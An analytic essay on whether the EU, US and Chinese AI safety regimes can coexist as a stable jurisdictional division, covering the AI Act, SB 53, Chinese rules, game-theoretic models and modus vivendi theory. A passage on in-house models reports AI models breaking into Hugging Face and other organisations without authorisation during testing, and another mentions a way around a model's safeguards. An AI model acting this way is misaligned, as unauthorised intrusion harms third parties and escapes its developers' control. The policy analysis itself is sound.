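# Can Rival National AI Safety Regimes Divide the World Stably?

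## The rival regimes and where their rules meet

AI safety regulation is the branch of technology law concerned with harm from AI models. It determines who must test a model, what its maker must disclose, and when a government may keep it off the market. No international body has authority over these questions, so governments answer them separately. The European Union, the United States and China, whose answers matter most for the most capable models, have built systems that differ in method and, more problematically, in purpose. Whether such systems can last side by side, each governing its own market or territory and leaving the others alone, depends first on what they contain and where they overlap.

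A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its *developer* is the company or laboratory that trains it, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States or DeepSeek in China. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download and run because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are public. A *regime* is the set of laws, agencies and practices that a jurisdiction uses to govern the safety of AI models.

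### The European Union

The EU governs frontier models through the 2024 AI Act's rules for *general-purpose AI models*, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks competently. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, images or video. A developer that puts such a model on the market under its own name, which the Act calls a provider, must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

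Providers of models with *systemic risk* have heavier duties. The Act presumes such risk above 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower figure, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, though it may argue that the model poses no such risk. It must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from theft. Releasing a model openly lightens some of the basic duties but none of these heavier ones. Developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice published in July 2025.

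The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require corrective measures, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Under *Article 101*, which the European Commission publishes online, fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. A provider can be fined just for withholding information or refusing access to its model. The EU has postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office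 Actually Have?* points out that the delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

So far the Office has mostly requested information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging it to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines. The letter also rightly points out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and that the EU needs more capacity to check them. Staffing is part of the problem. Lawfare cites an estimate by Pour Demain, a policy group that signed the letter, that supervising general-purpose models will need at least 160 people by 2030.

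### The United States

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, and the Trump administration has mostly tried to keep states from regulating AI. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in a March 2026 framework the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating model development. Congress has been less keen to restrict the states. The Senate had earlier voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill.

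Washington's attitude shifted somewhat in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules up to June 2026, the White House then considered requiring government review before release. The executive order issued in June instead set up a voluntary scheme, in which participating companies give the government access to their models before deployment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

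Binding duties come from the states, mainly from California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, assess and manage catastrophic risks, and report incidents. In July 2025 legislators added a requirement to hire an outside evaluator, but they later removed it, so developers need only disclose whether they used one. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Illinois has since approved a bill requiring outside evaluation, which suggests that the minimum requirements in America are still changing. They may change further after the new Congress sits. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, partly, as Uuk notes, because voters were worried about AI and data centres.

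### China

China regulates AI through a growing set of specific rules, which the Cyberspace Administration of China draws up with other ministries, rather than through a single statute like the European one. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* covers these rules up to April 2026. The Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, in force since 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. They require a provider whose service could sway public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Local regulators have acted against services that skipped the filing. Since September 2025, providers have also had to mark synthetic content with one label that people can see or hear and another hidden in the file.

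Testing and review have since expanded. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, brought AI into national legislation for the first time and calls for stronger risk assessment. In April 2026, ten departments issued a trial guideline that instructs companies to set up ethics committees and ties ethical review to algorithm filing. Government departments organise a compulsory expert review of systems that can influence public opinion, affect people's emotions or make safety-critical decisions autonomously. More than 50 technical standards, as of early 2026, provide more detailed specifications.

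China's rules focus on controlling content in advance. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) argues that officials shape these obligations largely through interpretation, which spares companies lawsuits but exposes them to selective enforcement. A foreign government that wanted to rely on Chinese approval of a model would therefore have to judge how officials apply the rules, which it could not do from the published text alone.

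### What each regime is trying to prevent

The regimes agree more on how to regulate AI than the politics suggest. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including the EU's Code of Practice, six American state bills and a set of voluntary company commitments, and found the same four elements in all of them: a written safety framework, its publication, an assessment of risks, and measures to reduce them. The comparison did not include China, but China also sets stricter rules for higher risks and requires disclosure.

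The regimes have different aims. The American state bills aim to prevent catastrophes involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes that a model commits with little human control and, in most bills, loss of control over the model itself. The threshold is high, at more than 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The federal government mainly fears that regulation will make the country lose its lead over China, and it has made exceptions chiefly where a model threatened national security. The EU worries about the catastrophes too, but its list of risks also includes large-scale manipulation, violations of fundamental rights and environmental harm. China's core objective is to maintain social stability while the technology advances, according to the second part of the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*.

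Governments that share a goal can use evidence to settle disagreements about how to reach it. If two governments both fear that a model will help someone build a biological weapon, they can run each other's tests and see which catches more. But no test can settle whether a model that talks freely about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 is safe, because a Chinese official would fail the model for answering and a European one might fail it for refusing.

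### Where a rule can attach

A government needs some link to a model before it can regulate it, and there are four obvious candidates.

The simplest link between a developer and a regime is the developer's home. SB 53 puts its duties on developers, and California can enforce them most easily against companies based there, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The EU relies mainly on place of sale. Its AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the company is based (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). China's Interim Measures similarly apply to services offered to the public in China.

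Jurisdiction can also depend on the user. When a model is part of a finished product, which the Act calls an "AI system", the Act covers organisations in the EU that use the product, and foreign organisations if its output is used in the EU. The user's nationality is a cruder basis; a federal order of June 2026 barred people who were not US citizens from two Anthropic models. Finally, jurisdiction can depend on where the computing power is located. A state has physical control over the data centres on its soil, and the United States claims some authority over machines elsewhere through export controls on advanced chips.

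These links can easily lead to different governments. For example, a Californian company might run its model on American chips in an Abu Dhabi data centre for a bank in Frankfurt.

| Jurisdiction | Link to the model | What it could impose |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Developer's home; origin of the chips | Export licences and limits on who may use the model; testing only if the developer agrees |
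| California | The developer | A published safety framework, risk assessment, incident reports |
| European Union | Sale in the EU; user in the EU | Documentation, evaluation, access for inspectors, fines, removal from the market |
| United Arab Emirates | Computing power on its soil | Whatever its own law requires of data centres |

The servers' location does not weaken the EU's claim, because the Commission treats offering a model through the cloud or a programming interface as placing it on the market. If the bank opened the service to the public in China, Chinese filing and labelling rules would also apply.

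The developer can meet most of these demands together, at some expense, by sending documents to Brussels, publishing a framework for California and obtaining a licence from Washington. The demands conflict only when one government forbids what another orders. For example, if the AI Office demanded access to a model and an American order prohibited giving foreigners access to it, the developer could not obey both.

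### Models that never go on sale

The EU's link is weakest where a developer keeps a model for its own staff, which is ordinary practice. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary on this problem, that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Companies also increasingly use their best models to help build the next ones.

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI attributed the "broadest confirmed role" to a research model it had never released, as Andrš (2026) recounts in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. An Anthropic model got into three other organisations without authorisation. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in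 from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the episode as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that lawyers contend it does not, because the Act exempts research.

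On the plainest reading of the EU AI Act, its duties on general-purpose models begin when a provider places the model on the market. The Act's definition of these models leaves out those in research, development or prototyping before that point. Article 2 also excludes models that a developer builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", as well as research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The latter exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

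Pistillo nonetheless argues that the Act can cover models used only in-house, based on recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the Act. Under this recital, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. "Putting into service" includes supply for the provider's own use in the Union. A coding agent that a Californian company gives to its engineers in Dublin would then bring the underlying model under the Act, although no customer uses it. The Commission's guidelines partly support this reading, since they count internal use if it is essential to a product or service for third parties, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. Another argument for some such reading is that, without it, the Act would cover narrow in-house systems but not general-purpose ones, which are usually more capable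 and more dangerous.

The research exemption then has to be narrow, or it would defeat the rule. Pistillo defines its limits by analogy with the EU's chemicals regulation, which favours scientific research under controlled conditions, in quantities below one tonne a year, over research aimed at developing a product. By that analogy, the exemption covers a small model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study it in isolation, but not a model that improves the company's next product. The analogy is only suggestive, because nothing in the AI Act refers to the chemicals rules.

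These rules leave considerable doubt about the July break-in. A test whose containment fails is a poor example of controlled conditions, and an agent inside another company's servers has reached the real world. But nobody planned the break-in as a real-world test, and Pistillo accepts that testing before internal deployment arguably falls outside the Act. If a model eventually goes on sale, the AI Office can also point to the provider's duty to manage systemic risk throughout the model's life, including development. That argument does not cover a model that never leaves the laboratory. A developer could also weaken the territorial link by keeping such a model, and its output, away from its European staff.

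California's SB 53 is reputed to be lighter than Europe's law, but it regulates developers' internal use of their models more clearly and firmly. It expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. China's Interim Measures, by contrast, exclude technology that a developer does not offer to the public in China.

Whether the AI Act covers in-house models matters a good deal to anyone hoping to divide the field by market. If the Act applies only to models that are sold, the division is fairly clear: Europe governs what Europeans can buy, and the developer's home government is responsible for what happens in the laboratory. If it also covers in-house models, European and Californian officials will supervise the same work, and developers won't be able to avoid the overlap by choosing where to sell. The Commission's guidelines do not bind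 the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. In the meantime, OpenAI and Anthropic have good reason to answer the AI Office's letters even if they dispute its right to send them, because they could be fined separately for not replying if the Act turns out to apply.

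## What a division is and when it counts as stable

A *jurisdictional division* is an arrangement in which each regime governs its own market, territory or developers and does not try to impose its rules on the others. Governments can agree on one by treaty or settle into one tacitly. Either way, officials must roughly agree on which models each regime governs, and they must leave other regimes' models alone even when they dislike how those models are handled. The first condition fails if European and Californian officials both supervise the same work in the same laboratory, and the second fails if a government threatens sanctions to change the rules another government sets for its own citizens.

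### Arrangements that look similar

Under *harmonisation* every regime applies the same rules, so regimes need no line between them. Governments are a long way from this. Fritz and Giardini, who oversee the Digital Policy Alert database of digital regulation, went through 11 AI rulebooks paragraph by paragraph and coded 70 requirements against the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Although 47 governments have endorsed those principles, the rulebooks differed in which principles they emphasised, what kind of rule they used and what each rule required. For example, China and the EU both pursue fairness through non-discrimination and data protection, but China adds content moderation and the EU adds human oversight.

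Fritz and Giardini consider a universal rulebook neither realistic nor desirable. They recommend *interoperability*, which means making rules work together while they remain different. Singapore and the United States have done this on a small scale, with a table that matches Singapore's AI Verify framework to the American framework for managing AI risk. Interoperability fits easily within a division because each government keeps its own rules.

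In *unmanaged fragmentation*, the rules differ, and governments have neither settled who governs what nor promised to leave each other alone. This is roughly the situation today. Fritz and Giardini counted more than 450 policy and enforcement developments aimed at AI providers in a single year. After an accident, a developer may have to notify several authorities, each with its own deadline and form, before it can concentrate on limiting the damage. But some of the alarm about clashing rules is overdone. A company does not break a permissive law by collecting less data than the law allows, yet *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) warns that a healthcare algorithm built for the EU's strict data rules may violate American state laws that permit broader collection of biometric data.

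Some researchers doubt that better coordination would bring the rules together. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which analyses official language from 2023 to 2025, concludes that the three big regimes govern different things, with the EU treating AI as a product to certify, the United States as an engineering system to optimise, and China as infrastructure that must stay in line with the political order. The paper infers that they are not really competing over a single asset. That inference goes too far, since OpenAI and Anthropic sell the same models on both sides of the Atlantic, but the analysis is some evidence that the differences will last.

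In a *sphere of influence*, unlike in a division, a great power sets the rules for weaker countries as well as for itself, and its rivals accept this. According to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), other states can ostensibly align with the United States, join a bloc centred on China, or stay out of both. The paper argues that some "swing states" can gain influence as go-betweens. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of a new body that China promotes, draws on the idea of *competitive regime creation*, in which dissatisfied states found their own institutions to contest the incumbents' rules. Such a body is compatible with a division if it writes rules only for willing members. If the great powers use these bodies to recruit everyone else, they are competing for spheres of influence.

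A *market-sharing cartel* is probably the easiest to confuse with a division. In a cartel, competing companies agree which customers each will serve, so that each can charge more. In a jurisdictional division, governments divide the authority to make rules, and any developer that meets a market's rules can sell there. A practical test is whether newcomers can enter the market. If American and Chinese safety rules permanently kept out the other country's developers, companies in both countries would earn cartel profits without having agreed to anything.

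Safety agreements between developers raise a related suspicion. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, called for *pacing the frontier*, or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. He also wants an antitrust waiver so that developers can coordinate on safety, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*. Such a pact would not divide up customers, but competitors that jointly hold back a product still risk breaking competition law.

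### Where to draw the line

Governments could divide authority by where a model is sold, where it is developed or who develops it. Suppose the Californian company serving the Frankfurt bank also trained its model in Abu Dhabi.

If governments divide by market, the EU governs the sale to the bank but not the use of the same model in Texas. Developers can adapt by releasing models at different times in different places. A Governance AI study found that data protection rules had delayed or blocked 11% of advanced model releases in Europe compared with the United States, according to Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026). The main weakness of dividing by market is the in-house model, which Andrš connects to recursive self-improvement, where AI systems create new versions of themselves.

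An American company might train a model in the United Arab Emirates and sell it in Germany. If countries divide authority by where a model is developed, the Emirates supervises the training and Germany relies on its judgement. If they divide it by developer, American authorities govern the company wherever it trains or sells. The company then has a single supervisor, though it could move its headquarters to get a less strict one. Both divisions also give producing countries power over everyone else's supply.

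Under a division by developer, a government can regulate its own companies without writing another country's laws and still deprive people there of access to AI models. In June 2026, a US federal order led Anthropic to halt access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital commissioner, protested that Europe was an economic opportunity and a reliable partner, not a security risk, as News.at reported in *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026). The EU waited three months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model, judging by Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

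### Four senses of stability

A division is stable only if no party can gain by leaving or breaking it while the others keep to it. Game theorists call such an arrangement a *Nash equilibrium*.

A stricter requirement is that no group of countries can gain by switching rules together. Suppose three small countries follow American AI rules but would all prefer European ones. None will switch alone, because it would lose easy trade with the other two, so their present arrangement is a Nash equilibrium. But all three would be better off if they switched together, and the arrangement might not last if their governments negotiated a joint switch.

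Stability can also mean that a division survives shocks, such as an accident, a new government or a jump in capabilities. *Interests, Power, Knowledge* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, 1996) reviews research on international regimes, which are rules that several states share. These correspond to the division itself, not to any one country's laws. The review distinguishes a regime's *effectiveness*, meaning that members keep the rules and the rules achieve their purpose, from its *resilience*, meaning that it lasts when circumstances change. A shift in power is one of the shocks that theorists have studied most. Under the theory of *hegemonic stability*, a dominant state supplies the shared rules, and the rules weaken as its lead shrinks. The theory has little empirical support as a general account. Studies of the Arctic and of East-West relations found several sets of rules that states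 had created without a dominant power.

An arrangement can be a Nash equilibrium and still collapse after a small disturbance. Berg and Kim (2016), in *Equilibrium National Border and Its Stability*, model people with different tastes choosing between two countries. An even split is always an equilibrium, because the person at the border is indifferent between the two. But if a few people cross, the country they join collects more tax and provides better public services, which may tempt their neighbours to follow, and then their neighbours' neighbours. The border holds only if people's tastes differ enough to outweigh the attraction of the larger country. A division between two AI regimes could collapse in the same way if the benefits of belonging to a regime grow with its membership. In that case, the more governments differed in what they wanted, the more stable the division would be.

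Finally, people may call a division stable because its members think it legitimate, but a legitimate arrangement can still change. When states negotiated over communications satellites, the leading countries accepted egalitarian principles because they assumed only the detailed rules would matter. Poorer countries later rallied around those principles and won reforms, according to a study by Schrogl that Hasenclever and colleagues discuss. Schrogl adds that the reforms would not have happened unless the poorer countries had also become stronger.

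A division between rival AI regimes can reasonably be called stable if no government or developer, alone or with others, gains by leaving or overturning it, and if it survives ordinary shocks. This definition doesn't require legitimacy, because self-interest can sustain a division that nobody admires. But governments that resent a division are more likely to use a shock as an excuse to end it.

### Rivals who want a standard, but not the same one

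Two governments may both want a common standard and still fail to agree on one. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner explains this using the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Many theories of cooperation start from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both sides would be better off cooperating, but each gains by cheating, so they don't reach the frontier. Monitoring can help them reach it. Krasner argues that in global communications, states mostly disagreed about which point on the frontier to choose.

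This case resembles the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two people want to spend the evening together but one prefers the theatre and the other prefers dancing. Once both are at the theatre, neither gains by leaving to dance alone. The main obstacle is therefore agreeing on who gets their way, not cheating, so inspectors would not solve the problem. Between states, who gets their way depends largely on power.

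Hasenclever and colleagues describe three ways Krasner thinks states use this power. They can decide who takes part, for example by leaving weaker countries out of the talks. They can decide who moves first, which helps if the other side believes the first move is irrevocable. The EU moved early with the AI Act, but postponing the rules on high-risk uses has made its commitment look less firm. States can also use threats and promises to change what the other side wants. Washington could, for instance, offer advanced chips only to countries that accept American testing. Bargaining strength comes partly from needing the deal less, because a government that doesn't need a common standard can credibly walk away.

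States created shared rules for some kinds of communication but not others. They needed rules for radio frequencies, because two countries transmitting on the same frequency interfere with each other, so they created them and revised them as power shifted. Even weak countries had some influence, because the International Telecommunication Union gave each state one vote. States created no shared rules for radio broadcasting or satellite imaging, because power was lopsided and they disagreed on basic principles.

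AI safety is probably closer to broadcasting. A lax AI law in one country can cause harm in another, but it does not disable the other country's law the way a badly placed transmitter ruins reception. Governments can therefore keep what the political scientist Daniel Drezner calls rival standards for a long time.

### Economies of scale and differences in taste

Krasner's account does not explain why two governments would want a common standard in one field but not in another. Alesina and Spolaore's *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997) offers an answer, although it is about countries. A larger jurisdiction costs less per person because more taxpayers share the fixed cost of courts, armies and ministries, but it also contains more people who disagree about what those institutions should do. Whether a country grows or breaks up depends on whether the savings outweigh the disagreements.

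AI testing involves a similar trade-off. A team that can check whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon costs about the same whether it serves five million people or five hundred million, so one agency for the world would be cheapest. But that agency would also have to decide questions on which countries disagree, such as whether a model may discuss Tiananmen Square.

Spolaore (2012), in *The Economics of Political Borders*, illustrates the trade-off with three equally populous regions, North, Centre and South. Suppose a government's fixed cost is 9 per person if each region governs itself and 3 if they unite, so union saves everyone 6. The united government adopts the Centre's policy, which is the median choice, and people in the North and South each suffer a loss of 7.5 from a policy they don't like. Since 7.5 is more than 6, they vote to leave, and with two-thirds of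 the votes they win. Yet with one person per region, the union would save 18 in total, while losses would total only 15. In Spolaore's model, a majority votes to leave a union with a net benefit whenever each dissatisfied person's loss is between two-thirds of the fixed cost per person under self-government and all of it. In this example, that range is 6 to 9.

Compensation could save the union. If each person in the Centre paid 5, and each person in the North and South received 2.5, everyone would be better off by 1 than under separation. But once the regions have united, the Centre can stop paying, and the North and South may find it hard to leave. A promise of compensation needs outside support. Spolaore's example is a 1971 treaty between Italy and Austria, which provided for greater autonomy in the German-speaking province of Bolzano and sent disputes to the International Court of Justice.

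Alesina and Spolaore find that economic integration increases the number of countries, because a small country that can sell to the whole world depends less on a large home market. This suggests that governments can keep separate AI rules without losing much if models still move easily across borders.

However, the analogy is weakest here because a country can have its own flag and parliament without putting many obstacles in the way of trade, whereas different AI rules are themselves an obstacle. Even ordinary borders hinder trade by more than tariffs alone would. Trade within a country is easier partly because the law is the same throughout, according to an Independent Institute review of Alesina and Spolaore's later book. In *What's Happening to the Number and Size of Nations?*, an article for E-International Relations, Alesina and Spolaore note that Canadian provinces trade far more with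 each other than Canada does with the United States, despite a free trade agreement.

### A small model

A small model can combine these ideas. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

Two blocs, one with strict AI rules and one with lax rules, start with separate standards, which gives each a payoff of 0. If one bloc adopts the other's standard, both gain *k* from having a single market, but the adopter also loses *d* from living under foreign rules, for a total of *k* − *d*. With *k* = 3 and *d* = 5, the adopter would get −2, so both blocs keep their own standards. If *d* were only 1, the adopter would get 2 and the other bloc 3. Both would then want a common standard but argue about whose it should be, as in Krasner's game.

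Even with *d* = 5, where neither bloc gains by moving alone, the two might still strike a deal. The bloc whose standard prevails gains 3 and the adopter loses 2, so a payment of 2.5 to the adopter would leave both better off. Ignoring any harm across the border, such a deal is possible unless *d* is more than twice *k*, which here means more than 6. At lower values of *d*, the division depends partly on the blocs not trusting each other's promises to pay.

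Now suppose that the lax bloc's models do harm in the strict bloc, for example because criminals use them there. Economists call this a *spillover*. Suppose it costs the strict bloc *e* = 2 a year, and the strict bloc could end it by coercion, perhaps with sanctions, at a cost of *c* = 4 a year. Tolerating the harm costs less than coercion. But if *e* doubles every year, it equals *c* after one year and reaches 8 after two. The strict bloc then has reason to coerce, although neither side has changed its values or broken a promise.

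Developers also choose whether to stay in a market, and they stay as long as complying with its rules costs less than the market is worth to them. If a market is worth 10 to a developer and compliance costs 7, the developer stays. A new requirement costing another 4 would raise the total to 11, and the developer would leave.

The model therefore gives three conditions for a stable division.

| Condition | What it requires | In the example |
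|---|---|---|
| No wish to merge | *d* greater than *k* for each bloc, or greater than 2*k* if blocs can pay each other and there is no spillover | Holds without payments (5 > 3), fails with them (5 < 6) |
| No wish to coerce | *e* less than *c* | Holds at first (2 < 4), fails after two years (8 > 4) |
| No wish to exit | Compliance cost less than the market's value | Holds (7 < 10), fails after the new duty (11 > 10) |

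The exit condition matters more to some regimes than to others. OpenAI left China entirely in 2024, as Fritz and Giardini note, but China still had domestic developers to govern, and they could supply its users. A regime that relies on foreign models must either relax its rules or do without those models if their developers leave.

### What the model leaves out

The blocs in the model care only about their own gains and losses, but real governments also compare themselves with their rivals. A state may refuse a deal that would make it richer if its rival would gain twice as much and might use that advantage against it. The political scientist Joseph Grieco found evidence of this in the Tokyo Round of trade talks in the 1970s, as Hasenclever and colleagues describe. The talks produced six codes on trade barriers other than tariffs, and the European Community stood to gain from those on technical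 barriers and government procurement. But it feared that the United States and Japan would gain more in critical technologies, and those codes failed. Governments that think this way about AI would stay apart even if *k* were greater than *d*. They might also accept greater losses from coercion than they suffer from the harm, if their rival would lose still more.

The model also assumes that coercion works, but the target may fight back. In another version of his three-region example, Spolaore has the Centre and the would-be leavers spend resources on a conflict. With the numbers used earlier, the leavers win only one time in three. A strict bloc that expected its sanctions to fail two times out of three would tolerate much more harm before trying them.

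Spillovers can hurt both sides, particularly if the danger is a catastrophe. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers two blocs that have agreed to restrain their AI race. In deciding whether to defect, each must weigh a higher chance of winning against a higher risk of a disaster that harms both. The most stable agreement is therefore the one that gives the first defector the smallest head start. This is a tougher requirement than any of the three conditions in the table, because if victory would be decisive, a bloc might take a gamble that is terrible for everyone on average.

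A yearly comparison of *e* and *c* also leaves out some effects of time. If coercing once ended the harm for good, the strict bloc would have to count all the future harm it avoided, and a patient government would act sooner. Danger can also depend on what the parties have already built. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Once the more advanced firm's capabilities exceed the level of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk does not fall as the gap widens. If the underlying hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium, and two firms whose capabilities start level with safety cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown in the class of equilibria that the paper mainly studies. The model is of firms, not governments, but the result suggests that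 rivals may find restraint hardest to sustain while the danger still seems small.

People within a bloc also want different things. Washington and California disagree about AI, and officials may want a larger jurisdiction for their own benefit. Spolaore shows that rulers who can ignore their citizens' preferences favour inefficiently large states, because they can extract more from them. A regulator who gained budget and prestige from governing foreign companies might similarly resist a division that suited the public. Preferences also change. In the Low Countries, religion once did much to determine the borders, but language later became the more important difference. People could come to object less to foreign AI rules if voters in different countries began to fear the same accidents, or more if a government taught its citizens to see foreign models as a threat.

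## Modus vivendi: peace without agreement on values

Two AI regimes may stay separate because each dislikes the other's rules, but they may not always leave each other in peace. Political philosophers have studied a similar problem inside countries, where people with different religions and moral beliefs must live under one government. A *modus vivendi*, Latin for "way of living", is a peace that people keep because it serves their interests, even though they don't agree on values. The American philosopher John Rawls believed that such a peace lasts only by luck. His critics think it can last much longer than he believed, and that people may never get anything better.

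### Rawls's argument

Most readers know the argument from Rawls's book *Political Liberalism* (1993), but its steps already appear in his article *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987). It uses the example of a treaty between two states whose aims conflict. Prudent negotiators write the treaty so that neither state gains by breaking it, and so that both know this. Each then keeps it out of national interest, which includes an interest in being known for honouring treaties. In the language of game theory, the treaty is a Nash equilibrium. Rawls's reasoning then runs roughly as follows:

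1. The parties keep a modus vivendi because, at their present strength, keeping it serves them better than breaking it.
2. Each would still pursue its own aims at the other's expense if it could.
3. Their relative strength changes over time.
4. The peace therefore lasts only as long as these changes happen not to make breaking it worthwhile.

Rawls's alternative is an *overlapping consensus*, in which people endorse the same rules for different moral reasons. In his example, one group supports toleration because its religion teaches that faith must be free. Another follows Kant or Mill and values individual freedom in every part of life. A third has no wider doctrine and thinks the political benefits of toleration are reason enough. All three would still support toleration if they became dominant, because they didn't adopt it out of weakness.

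Rawls's test is whether a party would keep to the rules if it became the strongest. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century would have failed it, since both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Suppose Washington and Beijing agree not to interfere with each other's AI rules. Washington passes the test if it would still keep the agreement after American developers had gained a decisive lead. Promises that the two governments make while they are roughly equal are poor evidence that either would pass.

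Rawls was writing about citizens of a constitutional democracy, who already share a political tradition. He hoped to extend his theory to relations between states later, and he agreed with Kant that a world state would either be a tyranny or suffer constant civil war. The governments of the EU, the United States and China have much less in common than the citizens Rawls had in mind. They could probably reach an overlapping consensus on a few points, such as preventing engineered pandemics, but not on free speech.

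The weakest step in Rawls's argument is the inference that parties will break their promises when their relative strength changes. In a working democracy, power changes hands regularly, and the winners mostly respect the constitution, partly because they expect to lose some day and will then want its protection. A peace based on interest can therefore survive many shifts in power if the parties think the shifts are reversible. It is in much more danger if one side expects to win permanently, which political scientists analyse as a commitment problem. Rawls's worry is more serious for AI than for ordinary politics to the extent that governments expect a lead in AI to be permanent.

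### Peace as a shared good

In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), the British philosopher John Gray defends modus vivendi as an ideal, not just a fallback. As a *value pluralist*, he holds that there are many good ways to live, that some conflict, and that no common measure ranks them all. A day trader and a monk may both live well, but nobody can combine the two lives without losing something from each. Since people will always have reason to live differently, Gray thinks they need common institutions rather than common values.

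Gray holds that peace and justice are universal goods and that some regimes are thoroughly illegitimate. If two governments value peace for its own sake, each has a reason to keep it even when one grows stronger, so Rawls was wrong to assume that only self-interest sustains a modus vivendi. But Gray denies that peace always takes priority over justice. A government could sincerely value peace and still break it for a cause it considered just.

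In *Imperial tendency lurking in liberalism*, a review of Gray's book, Hausheer objects that some people do not want peace. A member of a warrior class might prefer to dominate others, or to go down fighting. AI regulators are not a warrior class, so Hausheer's other objection matters more here, which is that what one group considers peaceful coexistence another considers interference. When the AI Office demands access to an American model, Brussels can say that it is governing its own market, while Washington can say that Europeans are meddling with an American company. Both could sincerely support a division and still accuse each other of violating it.

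Fabian Wendt's position lies between those of Rawls and Gray. *The Moral Standing of Modus Vivendi Arrangements* (Wendt 2016) argues that some of these arrangements deserve more moral respect than others. Wendt's book on compromise also considers political values other than justice, notably peace and arrangements that can be justified to the people living under them. A government that recognises such values has a moral reason to keep a bargain it considers unjust. But a government with moral aims might make concessions only because it is too weak to win, hoping to do more good later. The resulting peace would depend on the balance of power as much as one made for selfish reasons.

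### Habits and institutions

Horton (2010), in *Realism, liberal moralism and a political theory of modus vivendi*, counts as a modus vivendi any political settlement that preserves peace and security and that its parties generally accept. His account does not rely on Gray's value pluralism, which is an advantage in practice because a Chinese official can agree to leave Europe's AI rules alone without first conceding that European values are as good as China's.

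Horton (2018) argues in *Political legitimacy and modus vivendi* that parties can also accept a settlement for a mixture of reasons, including moral ones. All of them consider it second best, and some may give up more than others. Over time, settlements build on one another to form an established way of doing politics, with its own standards of legitimacy. Horton dislikes the British government of the day, for instance, but accepts its authority because it was properly elected. He does not reconsider after each election whether obedience is still in his interest.

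Horton judges acceptance partly by conduct. People who use the courts, take part in ordinary politics and enjoy the benefits of an arrangement are parties to it, even if they have private reservations. By this standard, a government could accept a division between AI regimes while its ministers regularly complained about it, provided they took their complaints to the agreed forum.

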